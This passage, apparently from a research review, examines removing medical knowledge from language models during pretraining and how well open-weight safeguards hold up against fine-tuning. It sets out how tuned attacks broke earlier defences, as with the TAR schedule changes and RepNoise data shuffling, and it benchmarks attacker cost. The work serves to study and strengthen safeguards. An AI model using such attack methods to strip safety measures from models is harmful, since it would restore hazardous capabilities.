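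By this argument, the damage should end up concentrated on medicine, but ordinary training may not outweigh the suppression everywhere else. That depends on how frequent and how large the suppression steps are, and on how much the two kinds of text share. *UNO* (2025), which studies unlearning in generative models, calls alternating ascent and descent a naive way to protect retained knowledge and gives examples where it still causes catastrophic forgetting. Yao and colleagues likewise found that ordinary training on harmless examples did not preserve an already trained language model well. They got better results from a loss that kept the model's predictions on harmless prompts close to those of the original.

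Other researchers have nevertheless used the same counterweight. *CoPeP* (2026), a benchmark for protein models that keep training as their databases change, pairs each batch of current protein sequences with a batch of deleted ones. It subtracts the loss on the deleted batch, multiplied by a strength setting, from the loss on the current batch. The current batch teaches the model new information and is also meant to prevent divergence. *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (2025) similarly adds training on safe answers to redirect some of the movement that gradient ascent causes.

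The main DETER experiments used 50 ordinary steps for each suppression step, whereas *CoPeP* paired them one to one. The general loss finished at most 0.04 above that of the unfiltered model at all four model sizes, so the models did not collapse as finished models had. Applying the same suppression loss to a finished model, as a control, added almost no resistance to fine-tuning. Repair during the ordinary steps explains why a model might survive gradient ascent, but not why it should relearn medicine more slowly afterwards.

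### Unlikelihood against filtering and conditional training

Researchers explicitly trained models against unwanted text during pretraining well before DETER. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained models with 124 million parameters from scratch on 3.32 billion tokens. They had three separate goals: avoiding offensive text, avoiding personal details such as email addresses, and writing Python code that follows the PEP8 style guide. An automatic scorer rated each sentence or line of the training data.

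The study's unlikelihood runs applied the ordinary loss to text that scored well and −α log(1 − p) to each token of text that scored badly, where α sets the strength. Filtering dropped documents with poor average scores and repeated the rest to keep the amount of training the same. Conditional training put a marker for good or bad text before each sentence or line, and the model learned to predict both kinds of text. Users then asked for good text by starting with the good marker. The study also tested two methods from reinforcement learning, which did rather poorly.

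Unlikelihood greatly reduced offensive text but only slightly reduced leaks of personal details and style violations. The researchers then had another language model search over ten rounds for prompts that would provoke bad behaviour. Under this search, unlikelihood was by far the most robust method for offensive text and the least robust for personal details, where it did not clearly improve on standard training.

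Its effect on ability also varied with the goal. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the unlikelihood model trained to avoid personal details matched the standard model's accuracy, but the one trained to avoid offensive text scored very low. The unlikelihood models had the lowest scores on programming problems. The researchers also fine-tuned the models that had trained on ordinary prose on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, which gave these average scores:

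| Pretraining method | Trained to avoid offensive text | Trained to avoid personal details |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Conditional training | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood | 68.8 | 72.9 |

Unlikelihood substantially suppressed offensive text but also reduced the model's ability. It suppressed personal details only a little, with no measurable loss of ability. Unlikelihood may simply have had a large effect on one model and a small effect on the other, so it's hard to say whether a different strength would have given a better balance between suppression and ability.

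Conditional training performed best overall, reducing the average offensiveness score from 0.0141 to 0.0011 with little loss of ability. But it suits open-weight models poorly because the model still learns the unwanted text in full, and anyone with the weights can change the marker that stops the model from producing it. Korbak and colleagues aimed to control what a model writes. They fine-tuned the finished pretrained models only on harmless tasks, so they did not test whether unlikelihood training makes hazardous knowledge harder to add later.

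### Toxic text in OLMo 1B

The second study, *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (Wang, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025), aimed to make a model recognise toxic language without producing it, which is almost the opposite of DETER's aim. Its method, SLUNG, keeps risky tokens in the text as context for later tokens but changes the loss on them. One version, masking, sets that loss to zero, and the other uses an unlikelihood loss. Harmless tokens in the same document keep the ordinary loss, and predicting them pushes the model to understand the toxic words that came before.

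Wang and colleagues took OLMo 1B, a fully open model with about a billion parameters, from a checkpoint near the end of its pretraining and continued training it for about 4 billion tokens. They mixed in about 212 million tokens from Reddit documents that had failed a toxicity filter. A classifier rated 97 million of these tokens as harmless, 81 million as possibly toxic and 34 million as definitely toxic. They applied masking to the last two groups, but unlikelihood only to the definitely toxic tokens, because applying it to the possibly toxic ones slightly damaged the model. They attribute this damage to mistakes by the classifier, since unlikelihood trains the model against a mislabeled harmless token, while masking only skips it.

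Each model continued 2,000 prompts, and an automatic scorer rated how toxic the continuations were. Recognition was measured by how well simple classifiers, trained on the models' internal representations, could tell toxic comments from harmless ones. Ordinary training on all of the Reddit text produced the most toxic continuations. The original OLMo produced the least toxic ones but had the worst recognition. Both versions of SLUNG produced much less toxic text than ordinary training did and recognised toxicity better. With more toxic data, masking balanced low toxicity and recognition better than unlikelihood did.

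Neither masking nor unlikelihood hurt predictions on OLMo's usual pretraining text, but unlikelihood did worse than masking on harmless Reddit posts. Perplexity (the exponential of the loss, so lower is better) was 17.91 with unlikelihood and 17.14 with masking, a difference of about 0.04 in the loss. The original OLMo, which had not had the extra Reddit training, was worse than both at 18.78. The harmless posts came from the same source as the toxic text, and training against medicine might similarly make a model worse at biology, a related subject.

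A smaller test shows that training against a token can suppress the token but leave most of the facts around it, so a model's output may reveal little about what it knows. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo on facts about invented authors, treating only the authors' names as risky. With the unlikelihood loss, the model used a name in 1.5% of its answers, compared with 34.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. Yet it answered 22.3% of questions fully correctly, compared with 28.2% after ordinary fine-tuning and 3.5% before any fine-tuning.

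That result is a success for SLUNG but would be a failure for a developer trying to keep knowledge out. DETER does not let knowledge in this way, because its suppression steps never apply the ordinary loss to the rest of a medical document. Wang and colleagues checked that SLUNG's advantages survived fine-tuning on 150,000 ordinary instruction examples, but they did not fine-tune the models on toxic text or hazardous knowledge to see how quickly the unwanted ability came back.

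### DETER's comparison of seven losses

Glarou and Jaggi compared every loss in the first table except unlikelihood. They used the filtered corpus, the AdamW optimizer and models with 113 million parameters. Suppression began after 5% of pretraining, came once every 50 ordinary steps, and acted only on tokens that a classifier had marked as medical. For each model, they compared the rise in general loss with the number of tokens to parity.

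Gradient ascent gave the best trade-off. In related runs, it did better than past-self distillation when both had a general loss about 0.07 above the unfiltered model's. Gradient ascent on medical tokens required 1.81 times as much fine-tuning text as filtering alone, while past-self distillation limited to the top 1,024 tokens required 1.42 times as much.

The choice of teacher strongly affected how well past-self distillation worked. When the teacher was the untrained network, whose predictions carry no information, the attacker needed only 1.04 times as much text as with filtering alone. The damage to general loss was nearly the same as with the other teachers. A rolling teacher, replaced by the current model after every suppression step, raised the attacker's requirement to 1.45 times, about the same as the checkpoint from 5% of pretraining. Glarou and Jaggi warn that with a rolling teacher,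 any medical knowledge that survives one step passes into every later teacher, which could matter more under a weaker filter.

They tentatively suggest that gradient ascent succeeds because it opposes the model's medical predictions without specifying what should replace them, while ordinary pretraining builds useful predictions elsewhere. A loss with a fixed target adds an assumption about what the model should predict on medical text, and such assumptions don't seem to have helped.

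This fits the distillation results but can't fully explain the ranking, because truncated gradient ascent has no replacement target either. It differs from gradient ascent only in that it stops when a token's probability falls to the level of a blind guess. If gradient ascent really is better than its truncated version, then pushing the probability below that level must help. Yin and colleagues also found that continuing to lower the probability of already unlikely tokens made relearning harder. Unlikelihood would have been a helpful addition to the comparison, because it also has no replacement target, but its push fades as the token becomes less likely.

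The evidence for this ranking is weaker than the evidence for the main DETER results. Each point in the comparison comes from one pretraining run and one fine-tuning seed (one random ordering of the attacker's data). Glarou and Jaggi tried four strengths of gradient ascent, two each of most alternatives, and only one each of maximum entropy and local entropy, either of which might do better at another strength. They also compared gradient ascent with past-self distillation at 224 million parameters, using one strength each, and gradient ascent still appeared to do better. The largest models in the study were trained with only gradient ascent, using a different optimizer and whole documents, so the best loss at a billion parameters is still unknown.

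### Dropping the retain loss

Unlearning after pretraining usually includes a retain loss, which penalises the model for changing its predictions on general text. In DETER, this would be the divergence between the model's predictions on general documents and those of a frozen copy saved just before the suppression step. Such a loss has no effect when there is only one suppression step at a time, because the model and the copy are identical at the start of that step, so the divergence and its gradient are both zero. It can only affect training from the second consecutive suppression step onward.

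Glarou and Jaggi tested whether taking a second step and adding the retain loss was worth the extra compute. The rise in general loss here is relative to filtering alone.

| Suppression steps in a row | Retain loss | Rise in general loss | Fine-tuning text needed, relative to filtering | Cost, in ordinary training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 0.09 | 1.42 times | 1 |
| 2 | Yes | 0.09 | 1.43 times | 3⅓ |
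| 2 | No | 0.13 | 1.51 times | 2 |

The retain loss protected general performance when there were two unlearning steps in a row. But a single unlearning step without it gave nearly the same result with less than a third of the compute, so they dropped the retain loss and relied on the ordinary pretraining steps to protect general performance.

This test used past-self distillation at the smallest model size, again with one fine-tuning seed. Gradient ascent has no target to converge to, so it might benefit more from a retain loss, particularly if a developer wanted several suppression steps in a row.

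## Fitting the unlearning steps into the training run

Suppression adds a small loop inside an ordinary pretraining run. The developer must decide when the suppression steps begin, how often they occur, how large they are, and whether they share the optimizer's stored averages with ordinary training. Glarou and Jaggi tested these choices mostly on their smaller models. Of these choices, whether to share the stored averages had the largest effect on how much biology the model kept.

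### The training loop

The procedure starts with the filtered corpus, the forget set and a model with random weights. It also starts with two empty optimizer states, one for ordinary training and one for suppression. At every training step t, the program does the following:

1. Check whether suppression has started and whether t is a multiple of the interval P. If not, skip to item 4.
2. Draw a batch from the forget set and compute the suppression loss, which for gradient ascent is the average of log p.
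3. Update the weights to lower that loss, using the suppression state and a learning rate of cη, where η is the current learning rate of ordinary training. Repeat items 2 and 3 until there have been S suppression steps.
4. Draw a batch from the filtered corpus, compute the ordinary loss, and update the same weights using the ordinary state and a learning rate of η.

Item 4 always comes last, so the final update of the run is an ordinary one.

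| Setting | Meaning | Value in the main runs |
|---|---|---|
| Start time | Share of pretraining completed before suppression begins | 0% |
| Interval, P | Ordinary steps between rounds of suppression | 50 |
| Number of steps, S | Suppression steps in each round | 1 |
| Strength, c | Suppression learning rate divided by the ordinary one | 5, or 3 for the largest model |

The ordinary learning rate climbs to its peak over the first 10% of training, then gradually falls to a tenth of the peak. Suppression steps use c times the current rate, so their size follows the same curve. The first steps are therefore tiny even if suppression starts at 0% of training.

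The largest model trains on 20.6 billion tokens. Each batch holds 160 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 327,680 tokens, so the run takes about 62,900 ordinary steps. One suppression step for every 50 ordinary steps gives about 1,260 suppression steps. If the suppression batches are the same size, they use about 410 million tokens of medical text. The forget set is five percent of the corpus, or about a billion tokens, so no document has to appear twice.

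### Compute and memory

A suppression step takes about as much compute as an ordinary step, since both need one forward pass to make predictions and one backward pass to compute the gradient. The extra compute is therefore S/P, or 2% in the main runs. A loss that uses a teacher of the same size needs another forward pass, which raises the extra compute to about 2.7%. Glarou and Jaggi did not give the comparison models an extra 2% of training to compensate, which very slightly favours suppression in the comparison of general loss.

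The increase in memory is larger. *Effective Quantization of Muon Optimizer States* (2025) explains that training needs room for the weights, their gradients, the optimizer state and the intermediate results of the forward pass. AdamW stores two numbers for each weight. If the weights take up M, the weights, gradients and AdamW state total 4M, and a separate state for suppression adds 2M, or 50%. Muon stores only one number for each weight it trains, so a second state raises the total from 3M to 4M, or by about 33%. The increase is slightly higher in practice because the embedding and normalization parameters still use AdamW. At four bytes per number, the second state for the largest model would take about 4 gigabytes with Muon and 8 with AdamW.

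Some developers may prefer AdamW anyway. Rathi and Radford switched to it after finding that Muon undertrained their models as they added compute. Storing the optimizer state at lower precision would save memory. Earlier work cut the memory for Adam's state to about a quarter by using 8 bits per number. The suppression state is also unused between rounds, so a developer could probably move it to cheaper memory until the next one. The DETER experiments did not test either measure.

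### What an optimizer stores

A gradient from a single batch is noisy, so optimizers average it with earlier gradients. For each weight, AdamW keeps a running average m of the gradient g and a running average v of its square:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

It then changes the weight by −ηm/(√v + ε), where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. (This leaves out weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step.) The constants β₁ and β₂ are slightly below 1, so the influence of old gradients fades gradually. Dividing by √v makes the steps similar in size for weights with large and small gradients.

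Muon updates a whole matrix of weights at once. It averages the gradient matrix G in the same way, M ← βM + (1 − β)G, and then orthogonalizes the result (*Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, 2026). Orthogonalizing keeps the directions in M but makes the update equally strong in all of them, so the overall size of M doesn't affect the update. Muon's state is smaller because it has no counterpart to v.

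If suppression and ordinary training share these averages, each kind of step also applies gradients from the other. If β is 0.95 and the two kinds of gradient are about equal in size, 95% of the average used in a suppression step comes from recent ordinary training, and most of the suppression gradient is applied during the ordinary steps that follow.

If the suppression gradient is 100 times as large as an ordinary one, it enters the average with a weight of 0.05 × 100 = 5, compared with about 1 for ordinary training, and takes about 30 ordinary steps to fade to that level. During those steps, the model would be training on ordinary text, but its weights would move mainly in the suppression direction. With Muon, these updates would be full-sized, because orthogonalizing discards the size of the average.

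Glarou and Jaggi don't report the sizes of the two gradients, but a large gap is plausible. In *DualOptim*, Zhong, Luo and Liu (2025) made a fully trained image classifier unlearn some of its training images, and found that gradients on the forget set were much larger and more variable than gradients on retained data.

### Separate and shared states

In the comparison of separate and shared states, suppression started after 5% of pretraining. All losses are relative to the unfiltered model, and biology loss is measured on the non-medical subjects in bioRxiv.

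| Optimizer and model size | State | General loss | Biology loss | Medical loss | Fine-tuning text needed, relative to filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muon, 113M | Separate | −0.02 | +0.57 | +0.47 | 1.66 times |
| Muon, 113M | Shared | −0.01 | +25.60 | +10.99 | 1.62 times |
| AdamW, 113M | Separate | +0.07 | +0.75 | +0.75 | 1.93 times |
| AdamW, 113M | Shared | +0.05 | +14.13 | +13.83 | 1.79 times |
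| AdamW, 224M | Separate | +0.09 | +2.02 | +8.11 | 3.35 times |
| AdamW, 224M | Shared | +0.09 | +54.10 | +25.23 | 2.47 times |

Sharing the state badly damaged the models' predictions on biology and gave no extra resistance. A rise of 25.60 in the loss means that the probability of the correct token fell, on average, by a factor of more than 100 billion, which makes the predictions far worse than random guessing. In all three shared-state models, the loss rose more on biology than on medicine, the intended target.

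The shared state gave a higher medical loss before an attack, which made it look better, but nearly all of the additional loss vanished within the first few steps of adversarial fine-tuning, much as it does with RMU. General loss was almost the same with both kinds of state, so it didn't reveal the shared state's disadvantage either. A likely reason is that ordinary training repaired the damage on typical web text but did less for biology abstracts, which are less like that text. Each row comes from one fine-tuning seed, but the gaps in biology loss are too large for that to matter much.

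With AdamW, separating only m, the average of the gradient, isn't enough. When Glarou and Jaggi kept separate versions of m but shared v, general performance became much worse. The formula suggests why. If a weight's suppression gradients are much larger than its ordinary ones, a v that comes mostly from ordinary training is too small for suppression, and dividing by its square root makes the step too large.

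Research on unlearning after pretraining gives more mixed support for separate states. *DualOptim* proved that, under certain assumptions, separate averages lower the upper bound on how much the final weights vary between runs. It also found that they made unlearning more stable in image models. But Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *DualOptim+* that the gain in language models was marginal and sometimes negative. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to forget 20 real people by making its answers about them maximally uncertain. The model then averaged 48.0 on five general tests with a shared state and 41.7 with separate states, mostly because its score on school mathematics problems fell from 63.7 to 37.1.

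Their explanation is that forgetting and retaining do not always require opposite changes to a language model, so a shared average can hold information useful for both. They proposed keeping a shared average plus a separate correction for each objective, which raised the score to 51.4. An 8-bit version scored 50.7 and needed less memory than a single standard Adam state.

The forget and retain sets in that experiment were both questions about people. The two kinds of text differ much more in DETER, which may be why a shared average did more harm there. The DETER results are more relevant here, and they clearly favour separate states. An intermediate design might still do better during pretraining, but no one has tried it.

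### When suppression should start

Glarou and Jaggi compared starting suppression at 0%, 20% and 60% of pretraining. To keep the number of suppression steps the same, they ran one every 50 ordinary steps for the 0% start, every 40 for the 20% start and every 20 for the 60% start. They also adjusted c so that general loss was roughly equal. The biology column gives the rise in loss on correct answers to biology exam questions.

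| Model size | Start | General loss | Biology question loss | Fine-tuning text needed, relative to filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113M | 0% | +0.02 | +1.01 | 3.05 times |
| 113M | 20% | +0.02 | +0.90 | 3.01 times |
| 113M | 60% | +0.03 | +1.18 | 3.67 times |
| 224M | 0% | +0.03 | +0.73 | 4.07 times |
| 224M | 20% | +0.03 | +0.72 | 6.11 times |
| 224M | 60% | +0.04 | +0.96 | 6.78 times |
| 521M | 0% | +0.04 | +0.70 | 13.53 times |
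| 521M | 60% | +0.04 | +1.02 | 16.01 times |

At every model size, starting at 60% gave the most resistance and did the most damage to biology. Glarou and Jaggi conclude that early starts become more attractive as models grow. The biology results support this, because the extra damage from starting at 60% instead of 0% grew with model size, from 0.17 to 0.23 to 0.32. The resistance results are less clear, because starting at 0% gave 83% of the late start's resistance in the smallest model, 60% in the middle one and 85% in the largest.

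At 224 million parameters, the 20% start looks like the best compromise because it had 90% of the late start's resistance and did no more damage to biology than starting at 0%. There is no result for a 20% start at 521 million parameters, or for any later start at 1,030 million.

The late-start models also had a shorter interval between suppression steps, so the researchers ran a control at 113 million parameters with one suppression step for every 20 ordinary steps from the beginning of training. This model took two and a half times as many suppression steps as the late-start model and ended with about the same general loss. An attacker needed only 2.77 times as much text as with filtering alone, compared with 3.67 times for the late-start model. The shorter interval therefore doesn't explain the late start's advantage.

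The control still differs from the late-start model in suppression strength. It used a strength of 2.2 to match general loss, while the late-start model used 3.8, so the late-start model received nearly twice as much suppression per ordinary step in the last 40% of training. Heavier suppression near the end, with less ordinary training left to repair the damage, could explain both the added resistance and the added harm to biology.

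Glarou and Jaggi conjecture instead that, early in pretraining, a model may not yet have distinct internal representations for medicine. Gradient ascent on medical text would then disrupt features that the model uses for many subjects. It could single out medical features only later in training. Larger models might develop separate representations sooner, which would explain why they can tolerate an early start to unlearning.

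This idea fits the finding that late starts gave more resistance for a similar rise in general loss. It fits the biology results less well. If an early start disrupts shared features, it should hurt biology more than a late start does, but it hurt biology less at all three model sizes. Comparing the models' internal representations at different stages of training could test the idea.

### Two other studies of timing

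The start times of 0%, 20% and 60% come from *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to make models refuse harmful requests. The researchers pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. Each model trained only on safe text until its start time, then also on rewritten versions of harmful documents. Some rewrites explained why the content was dangerous, and others turned it into a harmful request followed by a refusal. In one set of runs, the researchers also scattered a special marker through harmful text so that the model would learn to predict the marker when it was producing something unsafe.

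The best start time depended on how the model generated text. With ordinary sampling, starting at 20% or 60% gave the safest models. After harmless fine-tuning on mathematics problems, which can erode refusals, starting at about 20% worked best. When the researchers used the marker to discard continuations that looked unsafe, starting at 0% was usually best, though starting at 20% or 60% made the models more resistant to an attack that searches for a string of characters to add to a harmful request.

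Sam and colleagues suggest that early safety training may interfere with learning basic language and concepts, which resembles the conjecture about undeveloped medical representations. They also suggest that the marker benefits from longer reinforcement. Models that began safety training earlier were trained on more safety data in total, which complicates the comparison, although more safety data did not consistently make a model safer.

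The other result appears to suggest the opposite. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* tested a delayed start to loss masking, the form of filtering that keeps medical tokens in the text but sets their loss to zero. It measured the effect of filtering by how much less compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same medical loss. Starting 40% of the way through training made filtering about ten times less effective by this measure.

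| Study | Training before the start | What then begins | Effect of starting later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glarou and Jaggi | Text with most medical documents removed | Suppression on medical documents | More resistance to fine-tuning, more damage to biology |
| Sam and colleagues | Safe text only | Rewritten harmful text and refusals | Often safer with ordinary sampling, usually worse with the marker |
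| Rathi and Radford | All text, including medicine | Loss masking on medical tokens | Much weaker filtering |

These results are compatible because the studies delayed different things. When loss masking starts late, the model learns medicine during the first part of training. In the other two studies, the unwanted text is already mostly absent during the delay, and only the additional intervention starts late. The studies also measured different outcomes. Sam and colleagues measured how readily a model complies with harmful requests, while Rathi and Radford measured medical loss before any attack. Neither timing experiment tested how quickly an attacker could teach the model what it lacked.

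Together, these findings suggest filtering from the first step and deciding separately when to start suppression. A developer who cares most about resistance has some reason to wait, while one who needs the model to do well in neighbouring subjects should probably start early.

### How strong to make the steps

Glarou and Jaggi tested the effect of strength by training models at four values of c for each of three sizes, with the start fixed at 60% and the interval at 20. The 521-million-parameter models used values of 2, 3, 3.7 and 5. Raising c from a low value made medicine noticeably harder to relearn and increased general loss only a little. At higher values, the benefit levelled off and further increases mostly raised general loss. Larger models gained more resistance for the same rise in general loss, and their resistance levelled off at a higher point.

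The paper does not explain the levelling off. Very strong suppression may mainly add damage that an attacker can repair in a few steps, as happened with shared optimizer states.

Stronger suppression steps can partly make up for longer intervals between them. In the smallest model, with suppression from the start, a strength of 5 every 50 steps and a strength of 2.2 every 20 steps led to nearly the same general loss. The strength per ordinary step was also nearly the same, at 0.10 and 0.11. The stronger, less frequent steps gave somewhat more resistance, 3.05 times that of filtering compared with 2.77 times. Two runs are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that more frequent suppression is not better in itself.

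Tuning c takes a lot of compute because each value requires its own pretraining run, followed by an attack to measure the model's resistance. Starting the unlearning steps late in pretraining reduces the compute needed, since runs with different values of c can branch from the same partly trained model.

Developers would like to find a good value on small models and reuse it on a large one. Glarou and Jaggi did this for the DETER models' ordinary learning rate, using a scaling method called μP that carries one tuned value across model widths. The suppression strength did not transfer as well. They used 5 for the three smaller models but lowered it to 3 for the largest to keep general performance comparable. The largest model's general loss ended only 0.01 above the unfiltered model's, compared with 0.04 at 521 million parameters, although the loss on general exam questions rose by about the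 same amount at both sizes. A value between 3 and 5 might have given more resistance while keeping general performance acceptable, but the paper reports only one strength for the largest model.

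## Testing resistance to later fine-tuning

Glarou and Jaggi find a model's tokens to parity by fine-tuning it on PubMed articles and, after every training step, measuring its loss on PubMed articles it has not trained on.

Let L(n) be the model's loss on the held-out articles after fine-tuning on n tokens, and let L₀ be the unfiltered model's loss on the same articles without fine-tuning. Tokens to parity is the smallest n for which L(n) ≤ L₀.

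The measure comes from *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. It suits small models because loss changes smoothly, whereas their accuracy on medical exams can stay near random guessing regardless of what they have learned. It also exposes defences, such as RMU, that look strong only before an attack.

### Why the attack needs tuning

The number of tokens to parity depends on the attack as well as the model. A researcher who chooses poor attack settings will need more tokens than a competent attacker would, and will therefore overstate the model's resistance.

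In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) retested two earlier defences that had this problem, RepNoise and TAR. RepNoise trains a model to turn its internal representations of harmful questions and answers into noise. Its developers reported that the model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. TAR unlearns weapons knowledge similarly to RMU, then trains the model against simulated fine-tuning attacks. Its developers reported that it resisted attacks of up to 5,000 steps.

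The original RepNoise test used the training examples in the same order every time. Qi and colleagues shuffled them and ran the same attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, the most successful run made the defended model almost as harmful as an undefended one.

Qi and colleagues tested TAR on WMDP-Bio, which has multiple-choice questions about knowledge relevant to biological weapons. The TAR model started at about 25%, the accuracy expected from random guessing among four answers. Its developers had reported that two attacks failed completely and that a third raised accuracy to about 45%. When Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, the best run of each passed 60%, close to the original model's accuracy before unlearning.

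TAR's resistance seems to have come from instability in the first few steps of an attack, when very large gradients damaged the model. Small changes to the fine-tuning schedule avoided this damage. Accuracy also largely recovered after fine-tuning on biology text that contained none of the unlearned material, so the knowledge had probably remained in the weights.

Averaging results over many attacks can also make a defence look better. TAR's developers reported an average over 28 attacks, only two of which used the kind of fine-tuning that broke it. Qi and colleagues recommend emphasising the worst case, because a real attacker can keep whichever attack works. They also want developers to state exactly what a defence has withstood, and they cite burglary ratings for safes as an example. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can resist an expert with common tools for 15 minutes. Tokens to parity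 can support a similar claim if the attack is a good one.

One solution is to search for the best attack on each model separately. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) did this for 21 open-weight models and nine kinds of tampering, with 40 trials for each combination. It kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning by no more than 10%. Without that limit, the search can select models that agree to harmful requests but are too impaired to be much help. Every model, including five with added defences, had at least one attack that raised its harmfulness above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. These tests measured whether models refuse harmful requests, and models that lack the hazardous knowledge might resist tampering better.

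Glarou and Jaggi also tuned the attack's learning rate for each model and each random ordering of the fine-tuning text, choosing the rate that reached parity in the fewest steps. The next lower and higher rates were always slower or never reached parity, so the best rate was not at the edge of the search range. They used the same optimizer for the attack as for pretraining, because switching to AdamW made attacks on the Muon models slower. The comparison between methods should therefore be fair for this type of attack.

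### Results at four model sizes

In this comparison, RMU and suppression are both used in addition to document filtering. The middle columns show how many millions of PubMed tokens it takes to reach parity, averaged over three orderings of the fine-tuning text.

| Model size | Filtering | Token filtering | RMU | Suppression | Suppression relative to filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113M | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 3.05 times |
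| 224M | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 4.07 times |
| 521M | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 | 13.53 times |
| 1,030M | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 | 20.36 times |

Suppression took the most fine-tuning to overcome at every model size, and its lead grew as the models got larger. RMU took between 1.34 and 1.47 times as much fine-tuning as filtering, with no clear trend across sizes. Token filtering rose from 1.26 to 2.16 times as much as filtering, but at the largest size an attacker still needed about nine times as much text to overcome suppression as to overcome token filtering.

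If anything, the comparison favors RMU. Glarou and Jaggi searched over its settings and kept the most resistant version among those with broadly comparable retained performance, allowing it to raise general loss more than suppression did. They also tried two other post-training methods, SimNPO and circuit breakers, which were less resistant than RMU.

Models pretrained with AdamW showed the same pattern with smaller differences. At 224 million parameters, the attacker needed 0.19 million tokens for filtering, 0.29 million for RMU and 0.64 million for suppression.

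### The same loss after pretraining

Suppression might have worked only because gradient ascent is a better unlearning method than RMU. To check this, Glarou and Jaggi applied gradient ascent to the filtered model with 521 million parameters after pretraining, using the same forget set. Since there was no more ordinary training to protect the model's other abilities, they added a penalty for changing its predictions on general text.

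| Method at 521M | General loss | PubMed loss before the attack | Fine-tuning text needed, relative to filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | −0.02 | +0.23 | 1.00 times |
| Gradient ascent after pretraining | +0.05 to +0.07 | +0.47 to +0.52 | 1.04 to 1.06 times |
| RMU after pretraining | +0.04 | +3.18 to +3.28 | 1.34 to 1.40 times |
| Suppression during pretraining | +0.04 | +11.10 | 13.53 times |

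Losses are relative to the unfiltered model, and the ranges cover two optimizers. Gradient ascent made the attacker's job more than 13 times harder when applied during pretraining, but only about 5% harder when applied afterward, where it also raised general loss slightly more. Because both used gradient ascent, the choice of loss function can't explain the difference.

However, more than the timing changed. A penalty replaced the ordinary training steps, and the model's loss on PubMed rose much less. The comparison keeps general loss roughly equal, but not the amount of forgetting before the attack. Stronger gradient ascent on the finished model might have added some resistance while causing more general damage.

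The RMU results suggest that a high loss before the attack would not have been enough to make the model resistant. RMU raised PubMed loss by more than 3, which means the correct token became over 20 times less likely on average, yet the attacker needed only about 40% more text than against filtering. Resistance seems to depend on the model continuing to learn ordinary text between suppression steps. Starting suppression 60% of the way through pretraining still met this condition and gave more resistance than starting at the beginning. Nobody has tested how short that period of mixed training can be before the benefit disappears.

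### How much fine-tuning twenty times is

The largest suppressed model reached parity after 2.09 million tokens, or about 51 attack steps of 40,960 tokens each. The filtered model reached it in two or three steps.

The ratio of 20.36 is less precise than it looks because the filtered model needed so few steps. If it had needed exactly three, the ratio would have been 17, and with exactly two it would have been about 25. Suppression would be far more resistant than filtering in either case.

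The ratio grew 6.7-fold from the smallest model to the largest. Most of that growth came from suppression, which took about 5.4 times as many fine-tuning tokens to overcome in the largest model (2.09 million, up from 0.39 million). The rest came from filtering, which became easier to overcome (0.10 million tokens, down from 0.13 million).

Larger models also train on more text, so it helps to compare the attack with pretraining. These figures assume 20 pretraining tokens per parameter.

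| Model size | Steps to parity, filtering | Steps to parity, suppression | Share of pretraining tokens, filtering | Share of pretraining tokens, suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113M | 3 | 10 | 0.006% | 0.017% |
| 224M | 3 | 11 | 0.003% | 0.010% |
| 521M | 3 | 39 | 0.001% | 0.015% |
| 1,030M | 2 to 3 | 51 | 0.0005% | 0.010% |

By this measure, suppression does not become more effective as models grow. The attacker's token count, as a share of pretraining tokens, fluctuates between 0.010% and 0.017% and is lowest for the largest model, so it grows roughly in proportion to pretraining. With filtering alone, the share falls more than tenfold, which means the attacker's token count grows much more slowly than pretraining.

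*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* found a similar decline for filtering in models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. Larger models needed less medical text, as a share of pretraining, to catch up with an unfiltered model. The decline was steeper for RMU than for any kind of filtering. In the largest models, restoring medical knowledge took 13 times as many fine-tuning tokens after medical tokens were removed from the training text as it did after RMU, and 1.5 times as many after document filtering. Token removal was almost nine times as resistant as document filtering, compared with 2.16 times in DETER's largest model. The two studies used different optimizers, filter thresholds and model sizes, and the large difference between their results suggests that a ratio from one set-up may not hold in another.

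How resistance changes with model size matters a great deal for policy, because the models that people worry about are much larger than these. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this question a strategic crux and says that it is "anyone's guess" how the number of steps will change for different safeguards. DETER provides only four data points, and the increases between them are uneven. Tokens to parity rose by 20% between 113 and 224 million parameters, more than tripled by 521 million, and then rose by about a third. The last increase might have been larger if the biggest model had not used weaker suppression, though it could also have been smaller with a different random seed. Extrapolating from these results to a model with 100 billion parameters would be guesswork.

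### Medical questions after the attack

An attacker presumably wants a model that can answer medical questions, and how well it predicts medical articles is only an indirect measure of that. Glarou and Jaggi therefore also measured the loss on the correct answers to four sets of medical questions. The model sees a question with no answer options, and the loss is the average of −log p over the tokens of the correct answer.

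The table shows this loss relative to the unfiltered model, before the attack and at parity on PubMed. There are no published figures for the largest model at parity.

| Model size | Filtering | Token filtering | RMU | Suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113M | 1.36 → 1.39 | 2.40 → 2.14 | 3.58 → 1.54 | 3.91 → 2.84 |
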